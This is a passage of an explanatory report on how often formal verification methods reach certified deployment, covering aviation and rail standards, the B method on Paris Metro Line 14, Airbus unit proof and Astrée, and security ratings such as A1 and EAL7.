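# How often formal safety methods proposed in research reach certified deployment

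## What it means for a formal safety method to reach certified deployment

Formal methods use mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis to show that a design or program meets a stated property. Work on them began in the 1960s as a way to prove programs correct, and researchers have since applied them to aircraft, trains, processors, cars and medical devices. An authority, or a body that it recognises, certifies a product once the applicant has shown that the product meets its safety or security requirements. A formal method has reached certified deployment when a product is in service and its certification relied on results from that method.

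Formal safety methods reach certified deployment less often than the number of published successes would suggest. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, list uses in aircraft, railway signalling, storm surge barriers and cloud services, among other areas, but find that software companies have not made formal methods part of ordinary development. They think many of the successes came about because one academic pushed hard, built a relationship with one company and adapted the tools to that company's software. A list of successes therefore cannot show how often methods reach certified deployment. Calculating that frequency also requires counting the proposals that never reached it, which takes a fixed definition of certified deployment and a rule for when to start and stop tracking each proposal.

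### Four techniques applied to one tank

Suppose a controller (the software or hardware that decides what a physical system does next) runs the inlet valve of a water tank 100 cm deep. It reads the level once a second. It commands the valve to close if the level is 90 cm or above, commands it to open if the level is 40 cm or below, and changes nothing in between. The level rises by at most 2 cm a second while the valve is open. The valve takes up to three seconds to shut, and water may keep coming in at the full rate until it does. The specification, which is the precise statement a proof has to establish, is that the level never exceeds 100 cm.

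In theorem proving, a person states the claim in formal logic and builds a proof that a computer checks. The arithmetic here is short. The level can sit just under 90 cm at one reading, rise 2 cm before the next, and rise another 6 cm while the valve shuts, so it stays below 98 cm. The proof turns this into an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves: *s* seconds after the command to close, for *s* up to 3, the level is below 92 + 2*s*, and after that it cannot rise. With symbols in place of numbers, the same proof covers every tank for which

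*c* + *r*(*T* + *d*) ≤ *H*,

where *c* is the closing threshold, *r* the fastest rise, *T* the time between readings, *d* the closing time and *H* the depth. For programs, the usual version starts from a contract for each function: a condition on its inputs and a condition that its outputs must then meet. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, describe the two steps that follow. A tool computes, automatically, what must be true for the contract to hold, and a prover then tries to establish it, usually with help from an engineer. The results can be very general, and the human labour is the price.

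Model checking needs less ingenuity. An engineer builds a finite model of the system, and the tool visits every state the model can reach. If the engineer rounds the tank's level to whole centimetres and lets the valve be open, closed, or in its first, second or third second of closing, there are 101 × 5 = 505 combinations, which a laptop can check instantly. If a reachable state leads to an overflow, the tool prints the path to it, which engineers find very useful. The result assumes that the rounded model is faithful to the real tank. Model checking also scales badly, a problem known as state explosion. Ten independent tanks like this one have 505¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁷.

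Abstract interpretation runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. The ranges include every value that can occur, and may include some that cannot. If the analyser keeps one range for the tank's level and does not record which levels go with which valve position, it has to allow for an open valve at 98 cm, and it raises an alarm about an overflow that cannot happen. Keeping a separate range for each valve position and each second of closing removes the false alarm. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues explain in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that such an analysis always finishes and never declares a faulty program clean, but is inconclusive on some correct programs.

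False alarms can take a lot of work to investigate. Engineers use abstract interpretation mostly to rule out general faults in program code, such as division by zero, because nobody has to write a specification for those. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe analysing a 200,000-line Airbus control program with Astrée, a tool for C programs from the École normale supérieure in Paris. The first run produced 467 alarms. The tool's developers had to add a new option to reduce the number to 327, and the engineers then continued with the rest. They had to examine every alarm because the tool assumes that execution stops at each one, so if they wrongly dismissed an alarm, the tool could miss a real fault later in the program.

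Constraint solving turns the question round and looks for a way to break the system. For the tank, the query is whether there is a reading *h* below 90 and four one-second rises, each between 0 and 2 cm, such that

*h* + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ > 100.

The solver finds that no such numbers exist, which amounts to a proof that the tank cannot overflow during those four seconds. Extending the proof to all time requires showing that every dangerous stretch looks like this one. If the sensor can read up to 3 cm too low, the solver immediately finds a case where the tank overflows. The sensor shows 89.9 cm when the water is at 92.9 cm, and four full rises bring the water to 100.9 cm.

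That sensor error would also invalidate the other three results unless the model included it. None of these techniques reveals that a specification is too weak, either. For example, a valve welded shut satisfies "never overflow" but lets the tank run dry. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, an article with co-authors from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory Onera, Moy and Ledinot (2013) concede that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. They also insist that engineers know and justify every assumption behind a proof, including the range of values from a sensor. When the proof concerns source code, someone must also show that the compiler preserved the property in the machine code.

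### Who certifies what

In aviation, national or regional authorities such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU approve designs. A type certificate means that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness requirements. The authority examines the software as part of that design, but it does not certify proofs.

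The amount of evidence the authority expects depends on the assurance level, which follows from the worst harm a software failure could cause. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the levels run from A to E. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
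| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries possible | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

European railways have a similar arrangement. The software standard EN 50128 and its 2023 replacement, EN 50716, grade software by safety integrity level (SIL), with SIL 4 the highest. An assessor independent of the developer reviews the evidence, and a national safety authority or the EU Agency for Railways authorises the train. Metros often fall under separate national rules.

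Computer security uses the Common Criteria, an international standard under which a licensed laboratory evaluates a product and a national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, issues the certificate. The levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and the highest requires formal treatment of the design. An EAL grades how deeply the evaluators examined the product, not how much harm a failure would cause, and it covers only the security functions that the developer listed in advance. EAL7 and level A are therefore on different scales, although each is called "the top level".

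The word "certified" causes worse confusion in machine learning. A paper that reports "certified robustness" for an image classifier *f* at an input *x* means that its authors have a mathematical guarantee of the form

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* of size at most *ε*.

In research on image classifiers, a "certified" prediction comes with a guarantee that no small change to the image will alter the label, though some techniques give this guarantee only with high probability. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images for which the label is right and the guarantee holds. The guarantee does not extend to the next image the camera takes. No authority has approved anything, and there may be no product, so papers that report certified accuracy count below as proposals or benchmark results.

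### Evidence, credit and tools under DO-178C

RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards, issued DO-178C in December 2011 to succeed DO-178B, which dates from 1992. The standard has no legal force of its own, but the FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A manufacturer may propose another way but has to persuade the authority that it is good enough.

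DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that could meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The objectives cover the software's development from system requirements to high-level requirements, low-level requirements, source code and the executable program. If an aircraft carried the water tank, "the tank never overflows" would be a system requirement. A high-level requirement might be that the software commands the valve to close whenever the measured level reaches 90 cm, and a low-level requirement would specify what one function returns for each input. At every step, the developer shows that the lower layer complies with the one above.

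Traditionally the developer shows this through reviews, analyses and tests. The developer derives the tests from the requirements, then uses a coverage analysis to check that they exercised the code. At level A the tests must show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. Moy and Ledinot put the cost of verification at up to seven times that of all other development activities on some projects. Manufacturers therefore have a motive to replace a test campaign with a proof, if the authority will accept the proof.

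Moy and Ledinot also note that, up to 2013, nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B was introduced. That record is strong, but it doesn't cover errors in the requirements themselves. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If those requirements are wrong, a level A program can meet all 71 objectives and still do the wrong thing, even when some of the evidence is formal.

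Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies a requirement, often in place of testing. The clearest early case is Airbus's "unit proof" technique. Engineers wrote the low-level requirements of C functions as contracts and proved that the code met them, instead of running unit tests as they had before. DO-178B had no provision for this, so Airbus worked with the authorities to agree on it as an alternative method of compliance. According to Souyris and colleagues, who work at Airbus and Onera, the argument to the authorities depended on showing that the set of proved properties was complete, because proving some properties of a function does not show that it does nothing else. DO-333, the formal methods supplement released with DO-178C, has since added such substitutions to the rules.

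The software that produces a proof needs scrutiny too. Tool qualification demonstrates that a tool can be trusted when nobody checks its output by other means. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a company that sells such tools, sets out five levels. They range from TQL-1, the most demanding, for tools that could insert an error into level A software, to TQL-5, for tools that could only fail to detect one. Most proof tools belong at the less demanding levels, and the FAA's conversion table for older verification tools assigns nothing more demanding than TQL-4. Qualification holds only for one project and one specific certification credit, so a vendor can sell a tool only as "qualifiable", and each manufacturer has to make the case again.

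NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* states that formal methods tools "have rarely undergone qualification in the past". The agency therefore paid for simulated qualifications between 2014 and 2016, and no aircraft depended on the outcome. One set covered the model checker Java PathFinder and the abstract interpretation engine CodeHawk. Another, which NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* describes, covered the model checker Kind 2.

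### The rules of the count

In this report, a method is a technique together with the kind of property it proves. "Abstract interpretation" is too broad to count as one method, since one use of it may earn certification credit years before another. Each method is at one of five stages.

1. **Proposed.** Someone has published the method in enough detail for others to try it.
2. **Shown on a benchmark.** Researchers have applied it to an example or a simulated system. Cofer and Miller, in *DO 333 case studies*, ran three kinds of formal analysis on a flight guidance system and made plain that the work was not a complete certification effort.
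3. **Tried on a real vehicle or plant.** Engineers have applied it to the actual software or hardware, or operated a vehicle with it. Dassault-Aviation's experiments on the flight control code of its Falcon business jets, which began in 2004, belong here.
4. **Accepted as certification evidence.** An authority has approved a product that then entered service, and the method's results met a requirement.
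5. **In routine use.** The method earns credit again on later products, as the developer's ordinary way of meeting that requirement. Unit proof qualifies, since Airbus used it on the A380, the A400M and the A350.

Certified deployment means stage 4, where the application for certification would fail without the proof. If the tests and reviews would have satisfied the authority by themselves, the proof earned no credit, even if it reassured the engineers. A new standard that permits a method does not count either, because the method may still go unused.

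The lag runs from the first publication of the method to the approval of the first product that relied on it, or to the product's entry into service if only that date is on record. The start date is harder to determine. Tony Hoare published the logic behind unit proof in 1969, Airbus engineers and their partners first presented results with their proof tool in 1999, and the A380 received its type certificate in December 2006. The lag is 37 years from the logic and seven from the tool. This report uses the earlier start, because the lag should cover all the time since the method was proposed, and records the tool's date beside it. For a new method that already has working software, the lag from the tool is probably the better guide.

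A method counts as abandoned if its sponsor cancelled the work and nobody took it up, or if ten years have passed without a new publication, software release or trial aimed at using it. The ten-year limit is a judgement call. Aircraft programmes are slow, and a five-year limit would misclassify methods that were only waiting for the next aircraft. A method that has neither reached certified deployment nor been abandoned by December 2026 is a censored case, and the calculation must treat it as unfinished rather than failed.

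### How the choice of event changes the answer

Whether Astrée counts as a certified deployment depends on these rules. According to the École normale supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 the tool proved, without human help, that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Airbus began operational use of the tool on the A380's flight control code at the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft first flew. A reader could easily count this as a certified deployment, because the proof and the software were real and both aircraft went on to carry passengers.

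But the A340 had been in airline service since 1993, so the authorities had approved the type a decade before the proof existed. For the A380 the evidence is less direct. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues named three tools that Airbus had qualified and was using to meet DO-178B objectives: Caveat for unit proof, aiT for worst-case running time and Stackanalyzer for memory use. They listed Astrée's run-time-error proofs separately, among techniques that Airbus was still validating for future development. They do not say outright that these proofs had earned no certification credit, but the inference is fairly safe because they treated credit as an important criterion and had good reason to mention it.

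| Event counted | Date | Years since abstract interpretation appeared (1977) | Years since work on Astrée began (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof about real airliner code | November 2003 | 26 | 2 |
| First operational use by the manufacturer | End of 2004 | 27 | 3 |
| First approval that relied on the proof | None evident by 2009 | 32 and still open | 8 and still open |

Astrée is one of the fastest transfers from research to industry on record if the first event is counted, but in 2009 it had not yet reached the third and was therefore a censored case. Abstract interpretation as a whole had reached the third event by then, because aiT, which rests on the same theory, had already earned certification credit.

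Another case involving Astrée shows why vendors' claims need checking. AbsInt, the company that sells the tool, credits it with a 2008 proof about the automatic docking software of the Jules Verne, a European cargo craft that supplied the International Space Station. But Bertrane and colleagues, who built Astrée, report that they analysed a version written in C, while the operational software was written in Ada. The case stays at stage 2 because the program they proved free of run-time errors was not the one that flew.

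## Railway and airliner software: methods that became routine

Paris Metro Line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Engineers developed its safety-critical software with the B method, in which they build a program and its proof together, and ran no unit tests on that software. This is probably the clearest certified deployment of a formal method, and Airbus's use of unit proof is about as clear. The other methods in this section are harder to classify as certified deployments, although engineers use all of them every day.

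### How the B method works

The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial designed the B method in the late 1980s. An engineer using B starts with a mathematical description of what the program must do and turns it into code in small steps, proving each step correct. Most other verification starts from finished code.

Suppose a line consists of numbered blocks of track, and the software must never let two trains into the same block. The abstract model holds only the position *pos*(*t*) of each train *t*, together with an invariant:

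*pos*(*t*) ≠ *pos*(*u*) for any two different trains *t* and *u*.

The single operation moves train *t* into block *b*, and the software may perform it only when *b* is empty. The tool uses this to generate a proof obligation, a small theorem that must be true for the operation to preserve the invariant. An automatic prover proves it at once, since after the move *t* is in *b* and every other train is where it was before, outside *b*.

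So far nothing determines how the software knows that a block is empty. In the next step, a refinement, the engineer adds an array called *free* with one true-or-false entry for each block, and a linking condition: *free*(*b*) is true exactly when no train is in *b*. The move becomes three assignments that a computer can execute:

*free*(*pos*(*t*)) := true; *free*(*b*) := false; *pos*(*t*) := *b*.

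The new obligation is that the linking condition still holds afterwards. The first assignment marks the block behind the train as empty, which is correct only because the invariant guarantees that *t* was alone there. If the programmer forgets the second assignment, *free*(*b*) stays true with a train in the block. The obligation is then false, so no prover can establish it, and the engineer finds the mistake before anyone runs the program. A real project goes through many such refinements until the model contains only constructs that an ordinary programming language has. A translator then turns it into Ada or C.

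All the proofs about this small model succeed even though it has a serious flaw. It puts each train in exactly one block, but a real train occupies two blocks whenever it crosses a boundary.

### Line 14 and its successors

RATP, which operates the Paris metro, decided to use B for its first fully automated line after a bad experience with automation in Lyon. According to Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021), a presentation of the main B tool, work on Lyon's Line D began in 1979, and the decision to automate it came during construction. The automatic pilot had budget and schedule problems, and engineers completed it only in 1992. The existing B tool was a prototype, so RATP, the French railways and the transport research institute INRETS paid for a five-year, €3 million programme to strengthen it.

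Siemens later used B for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport and for the Canarsie Line of the New York subway, where trains with and without the new equipment had to share the tracks. The figures below come from *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026), Siemens' slides *B in large scale projects* (2007), and a mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*.

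| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle | Canarsie Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 | about 273,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated | 86,000 | 158,000 | not given |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 | about 82,500 |
| Share that needed a person | 8.1% | 3.3% | not given |

Even 8.1% of the proofs is about 2,250, which is a lot of work. On the Roissy shuttle, people had to help with about 1,440 proofs, which took 4.6 person-months.

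For Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle, ter Beek and colleagues report that proofs entirely replaced the low-level tests. The engineers still ran integration tests and validated the whole system. This counts as full certification credit because, without the proofs, nobody would have checked the individual components and the safety case would have been incomplete.

CLEARSY, which sells the tool, says nobody has found a bug in the Line 14 code since the engineers completed the proofs, either in functional validation, integration, track trials or passenger service. Its *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) advertises "bug-free generated software for more than 20 years of operation". The claim covers only the safety-critical software written in B, not the whole line. RATP's Claude Hennebert was slightly more guarded in 1998, saying "the software was almost perfect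 the first time", a remark reprinted in CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). A collision would have made the news, but a minor bug could have been patched without public notice. Even so, the record is remarkable for 86,000 lines of code.

On the Canarsie Line, half the effort went into formalising the requirements, which meant writing down precisely what the software had to do. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* reports 28 person-months for this work and nine each for refinement, interactive proof and functional testing. Siemens' team concluded that the total cost, from specification to certification, was lower than with conventional development. The team was judging its own company's project, but Siemens also had to pay for the work.

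The flaw in the block model above has a counterpart in industry. Alstom used B for the part of its Urbalis 400 train control system that keeps trains apart. The proofs showed that the software conformed to its specification, but not that the specified algorithm kept real trains apart, because the software works with calculated positions rather than actual ones. CLEARSY, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf therefore used Event-B, which extends B to whole systems, to build further models relating each train's actual position to the zone that the software protects around it. CLEARSY did similar work for New York's Flushing Line, where the modelling revealed assumptions about other subsystems that engineers then had to state and communicate.

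### Interlockings and their data

An interlocking locks the points along a route and clears the signal only when the route is safe. Its logic consists mostly of tables of true-or-false conditions. ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025), in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, consider interlockings especially well suited to model checking, because engineers can also easily express the safety requirements in logic.

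State explosion makes railway interlockings hard to check. A station with 300 true-or-false variables has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of values, or about 10⁹⁰. The first paper on checking interlockings appeared in 1990 and several more followed in 1995, all about small networks or fragments of larger ones. A later study found that two standard model checkers, NuSMV and SPIN, could still handle only small networks.

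Researchers made progress by no longer visiting every state. Most rules about a signal depend only on the equipment near it, so engineers can cut away the rest of the station or divide it into parts. They also moved to constraint solvers, often through a technique called *k*-induction. To show that a property *P* always holds, the engineer puts two queries to the solver. One is whether any of the first *k* states of a run violates *P*. The other is whether *k* safe states in a row can lead to an unsafe one:

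*P*(*s*₁) ∧ *P*(*s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *P*(*s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ₊₁), where each state follows from the one before.

If neither query has a solution, *P* always holds. With *k* = 1, the second query often has a spurious solution, one that starts from a state the real station can never reach. Larger values of *k* rule out many of these.

Two other changes mattered for industry. Tools began to generate the model and the properties from the track layouts and interlocking tables that signalling engineers already draw up, so nobody had to write logic by hand for each station. Studies also moved from proving design rules, such as that two opposing signals are never green together, to proving directly the stronger property that trains cannot collide or derail.

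RATP cautiously introduced a checking tool that it had worked on with the Swedish company Prover Technology. In 2009 it tried the tool on the interlocking of Line 3bis, alongside a normal test campaign, and then put it into production use on Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. A rival tool from the French company Systerel has verified interlockings for metros in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara, and SNCF, the French national railway, has used it on its newest generation of interlockings since 2023. Ter Beek and colleagues report that by 2026 RATP, SNCF, Alstom and Siemens all routinely applied model checking to interlockings.

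Railway engineers also use B to check data. Suppliers write generic signalling software once and configure it for each line with data on track layout, speed limits and routes. A wrong entry can cause an accident even if the software is flawless, so engineers now write the rules for the data in B, and a tool checks every entry against them. Siemens expected three errors when it first tried one such tool, ProB, on deliberately corrupted data. ProB found four, and the extra one was a real defect that people had missed. This kind of data checking is now standard practice on railways worldwide and is probably more widespread than writing software in B.

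### What the rail standard asks for

CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, approved the first edition of its rail software standard, *EN 50128* (2001), in November 2000. Line 14 had been running for two years by then, so the standard came after the practice. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicts with EN 50128's successor, EN 50716.

ter Beek and colleagues write at one point that the standard made formal methods mandatory for the most critical software. That overstates it. The tables in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, make formal proof of components "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, describes the earlier rules in the same terms. A developer may decline a highly recommended technique by giving written reasons for the alternative.

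In practice, declining is easy. For components at SIL 3 and SIL 4 there are two approved combinations:

- formal proof, dynamic testing and a measure of test coverage;
- static analysis, dynamic testing and a measure of test coverage.

Static analysis can consist of design reviews and data-flow checks, so a developer can meet the standard without proving anything. If a project uses an approved combination of techniques, including one with proof, the independent assessor must accept it and may examine only whether the developer applied it correctly.

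Both combinations require testing. This leaves developers less room to omit tests than Line 14 had, although they may meet the coverage target during integration tests instead of testing each component separately. The committee was clearly not ready to rely on proof alone. It wrote in the introduction that nobody yet knows how to show that safety software of any real complexity is free of faults, especially faults in the specification or design.

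The committee is much more negative about machine learning. It marks the technique "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4, because engineers cannot trace requirements into a trained model or know how much of it their tests have covered. A 2026 draft amendment, described in the Estonian standards body's *Railway Applications* (EVS, 2026), would add guidance on this point but leave the recommendation unchanged.

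On the railways, formal development has a large share of a small market. Alstom has installed Urbalis 400 on more than 100 lines, and CLEARSY claims that software written in B guarantees emergency braking on over 30% of the world's automatic metros. In 2025, ter Beek and colleagues concluded that formal methods still did not pervade the rail industry as a whole, although it has produced more success stories than any other industry. According to the 2026 history, the use of B to write software has declined outside rail, partly because of the need for experts and the cost of exhaustive proof.

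### Unit proof and DO-333

Airbus began to bring formal verification into its avionics development in 2001, according to Souyris and colleagues. Its tool for unit proof was Caveat, which works backwards from a function's contract. Take a function that has to command the tank's valve to close at 90 cm. The contract is that afterwards

*h* ≥ 90 implies *cmd* = CLOSE,

where *h* is the measured level and *cmd* the command. Suppose the programmer has written "if *h* > 90, set *cmd* to CLOSE". On the path where *h* is above 90, the contract obviously holds. On the other path, *h* is at most 90 and the function leaves *cmd* alone, so the contract holds only if *cmd* was already CLOSE when *h* is exactly 90. Nothing guarantees that, the proof fails, and the leftover condition shows the engineer where the error is. With "*h* ≥ 90" in the code, both paths go through.

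A competent tester would also have tried 90, but testers must choose such values for every input of every function, run the tests, and repeat the work after each change. The proof covers all the values at once, and a tool can often repeat it when the code changes.

Airbus had to negotiate acceptance of unit proof on its own. Since 2011, any applicant has been able to use DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. Under it, an applicant may claim that a formal analysis meets objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests, for as much or as little of the software as it chooses. For example, the applicant could prove one property of the high-level requirements or every low-level requirement of one component.

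The conditions are strict. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The applicant has to justify each assumption. If proofs replace the tests of low-level requirements, coverage analysis loses its purpose, because nobody has run the code. The applicant must then show by other means that

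- the proofs cover each requirement fully;
- the set of requirements is complete;
- data does not flow between parts of the program in ways nobody intended;
- the program contains no code that the requirements do not call for.

Applicants who have proved a property of source code can use CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, to show that compilation preserved the property. Some tests on the target computer remain compulsory whatever they have proved, because a proof about a program cannot establish that the hardware behaves as assumed in the model.

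By 2018, Airbus had gone further and was revising all its design and verification processes around formal techniques. It was putting every design document that people write into a formal language so that tools could generate more of the rest. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, half of them at the company, described this work in *Formalise to automate* (2018) and wrote that formal techniques had "come of age" for large-scale use.

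### Astrée and the ranges of variables

Astrée analyses existing programs without requiring contracts. It uses abstract interpretation to compute a range of values for each variable.

Loops are the difficult part because flight control software runs one main loop for hours, and the analyser cannot go through millions of cycles one at a time. Suppose that in each cycle the program replaces *y* with 0.5*y* + *x*, where *x* is a sensor reading between −1 and 1 and *y* starts at 0. After one cycle *y* is within ±1, after two within ±1.5, after three within ±1.75, and the bounds keep growing towards ±2. The analyser therefore jumps to a larger bound, such as ±4, and checks whether it is stable. This jump is known as widening. If *y* is within ±4, the next value is within 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, so the bound is stable. The range ±4 is twice as wide as necessary, but it holds for every cycle, so the analyser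 can rule out an overflow.

Sometimes the jumps make a range far too wide. Delmas and Souyris traced some of the alarms in their 200,000-line program to SYNC, a routine that fades from one signal to another over a number of cycles. An input to one SYNC had a range of about −5,000 to 6,700, but the analyser's range for the output was some 200 times wider, from −1,000,000 to about 1,400,000. That output fed another SYNC, and the analyser's range for the second SYNC's output covered every number the computer can represent. This caused the overflow alarm and others further along. No setting available to the Airbus engineers could fix the problem, so they extracted a small example and sent it to the tool's developers, who found that the analyser was widening too often and added an option to make it widen half as often. Every alarm related to SYNC then disappeared.

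Astrée succeeded on programs that closely resembled one another, so an improvement made for one helped with the next. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reports a proof with no false alarms, after a few hours of computation, for large control programs that another tool had generated from diagrams. This success was hard to repeat on other avionics software. According to *INS*, a project summary from the French research agency ANR, a successor called AstréeA was applied to 1.6 million lines of Airbus code in which many tasks run concurrently. After four years it could analyse the whole program, but still with many alarms.

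Astrée also differs from unit proof in what it replaces. DO-178B and DO-178C require accurate source code, which includes freedom from run-time errors, but a manufacturer could already meet that objective with reviews and tests. Airbus could therefore benefit from using Astrée for years without any certificate depending on it.

### SCADE and the qualified generator

The "other tool" in such projects is a code generator, and the best known belongs to SCADE. Engineers using SCADE draw the control logic as a diagram of connected blocks. The diagram has an exact meaning, which it inherits from Lustre, a programming language that French researchers published in 1987. Every signal has one value in each cycle, and an equation defines it. The tank's valve would be

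*valve* = closed if *h* ≥ 90, open if *h* ≤ 40, and otherwise its value in the previous cycle.

Without a trusted generator, a team has to check the C code against the diagram by review and test, and again after each change. If the generator has the qualification that DO-178C requires of tools able to insert errors, the team can skip that comparison. The effort then goes into qualifying the generator and verifying the diagram. A similar CENELEC rule for rail replaces several requirements on source code with requirements on the tool when a tool generates the code and nobody modifies or analyses it afterwards.

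SCADE is hard to classify. Boulanger's *The use of formal method for developing railway safety critical software* lists it beside B as a formal technique under EN 50128, and SCADE includes a model checker for proving properties of a diagram. But it became popular because of the certification credit given for its code generator. The vendor qualified the generator through disciplined development and testing, without proving that the generated C always matches the diagram. SCADE's exact language made that qualification feasible, but most products built with SCADE did not rely on a formal method, as this report defines it, for their approval. This report therefore records SCADE but does not include it in the count.

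### What the successes share

These methods generally required each proof to be small, and engineers had to design the software to allow this. Line 14 had 115,000 lines of B, but its engineers divided the work into 27,800 proof obligations, about one for every four lines, and automatic provers could handle over 90% of them. Unit proof likewise takes one function at a time. A common explanation, that the methods worked on small pieces of discrete logic, fits interlockings, which consist almost entirely of true-or-false variables, better than it fits Line 14. Astrée is an exception because it handled more than 100,000 lines at once, full of decimal arithmetic, but only for one family of programs and one undemanding property.

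All of these methods had a stable specification. Railways have worked with the rule of one train per section for well over a century, and the rules change so little that CLEARSY reused much of its Flushing Line model on another New York project with a different interlocking. Airbus derived its contracts from low-level requirements that it already had to write under DO-178B. Astrée needs no specification beyond the rules of C.

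B and unit proof let developers skip test campaigns they would otherwise have had to pay for, and both have a clear certified deployment. Astrée did not remove any compulsory tests, and its certification record is the weakest of the three. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a manufacturer has little reason to argue with an authority over evidence that saves it no money.

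Each method also had a large customer willing to wait. RATP and Airbus financed trials, lent their engineers and stayed involved for a decade or more. By 2022 CLEARSY had put over 100 person-years into Atelier B. In both industries approval came before the relevant standard, so the publication of a standard would have been a poor predictor of approval. Line 14 opened two years before CENELEC approved EN 50128, and the A380 received its type certificate five years before DO-333 appeared.

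These are the features of methods that succeeded, and failed methods may have had them too.

### Entries in the record

Several dates in the table are uncertain and marked with a question mark. Abrial published an abstract on the B tool in 1988 and a fuller account in 1991, so the lag for B is either ten or seven years. Some histories also date the opening of Line 14 to 1999.

SACEM, which supervises train speed on the RER A suburban line in Paris, may be an earlier certified use of unit proof than the A380. It entered service in 1989, and *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) dates RATP's first use of formal methods to that generation of equipment. ter Beek and colleagues treat SACEM as an early application of B, but B had barely appeared by then, and engineers more likely used proofs in the style of Hoare's logic. If SACEM's approval depended on those proofs, program proof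 reached certified deployment after 20 years rather than 37. The A380 remains the entry for unit proof until someone establishes that the approval depended on them.

The 2009 interlocking trial ran alongside full testing and did not count toward certification, though the production use that followed probably did. But Swedish tools were already in use on real interlockings in the 1990s, and if an authority relied on their results, the lag from publication to approval could be under ten years. Checking configuration data with B counts as a separate method because it proves a different property, but there is no firm date for its first publication or first approval.

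AbsInt reports that Airbus has used Astrée on several aircraft series, and the approval of one of these may well have relied on it. Certification files are not public, so whether Astrée reached stage 3 remains undetermined. The date for SCADE is based on the assumption that the A380 was among the first aircraft with code from a qualified generator, and the true date may be several years earlier.

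| Method | First published | First certified deployment | Lag in years | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B method for software | 1988? | October 1998, Line 14 | 10? | 5, routine |
| Model checking of interlockings | 1990 | About 2010?, Paris metro | 20? | 5, routine |
| Checking of configuration data with B | ? | ? | ? | 5, routine |
| Unit proof (Caveat) | 1969 | December 2006, A380 | 37? | 5, routine |
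| Proof of no run-time errors (Astrée) | 1977 | None evident? | 49 and still open? | 3, tried on real software |
| SCADE with a qualified generator | 1987 | 2006 or earlier? | 19 or less? | Routine, but outside the count |

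## Processors, operating systems and compilers: requirements, cancellations and late successes

While RATP and Airbus wanted proofs for their own products, the American and British defence ministries wrote formal methods into official requirements in the 1980s and early 1990s and waited for suppliers to follow. A few did, but Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled the best-known American project, a British processor sold as "proved" turned out not to be, and the UK eventually dropped its requirement. Research groups later produced the strongest proofs about operating systems and compilers, although no authority had asked for them.

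### A1, EAL7 and the VAX security kernel

The US Department of Defense published its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. The highest rating was A1. To earn it, a developer had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the system's top-level design, and then show that the design obeyed the policy. The standard policy had two rules for a program *p* and a file *f*:

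*p* may read *f* only if level(*p*) ≥ level(*f*);

*p* may write to *f* only if level(*f*) ≥ level(*p*).

The second rule stops a program with access to secrets from copying them into an unclassified file. The proof was another invariant proof, which had to show that every operation in the design preserved both rules. The argument that the code matched the design could be informal.

Three products reached A1: Honeywell's SCOMP in about 1985, and network products from Boeing and Gemini Computers in the 1990s. So official demand produced a certified product within about two years of the Orange Book's publication, but it did not create a market.

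The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and kept much the same idea. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification*, EAL7 requires formal models of the policy, the functional specification and the design, with a formal correspondence between each, but only an informal mapping from the design to the code. Below EAL6 the standard requires no formal models. Probably no more than about ten products have reached EAL7, out of several thousand certificates. Some are data diodes, which let data through in only one direction and are among the simplest security products. A more ambitious one is ProvenCore, a small French operating system kernel.

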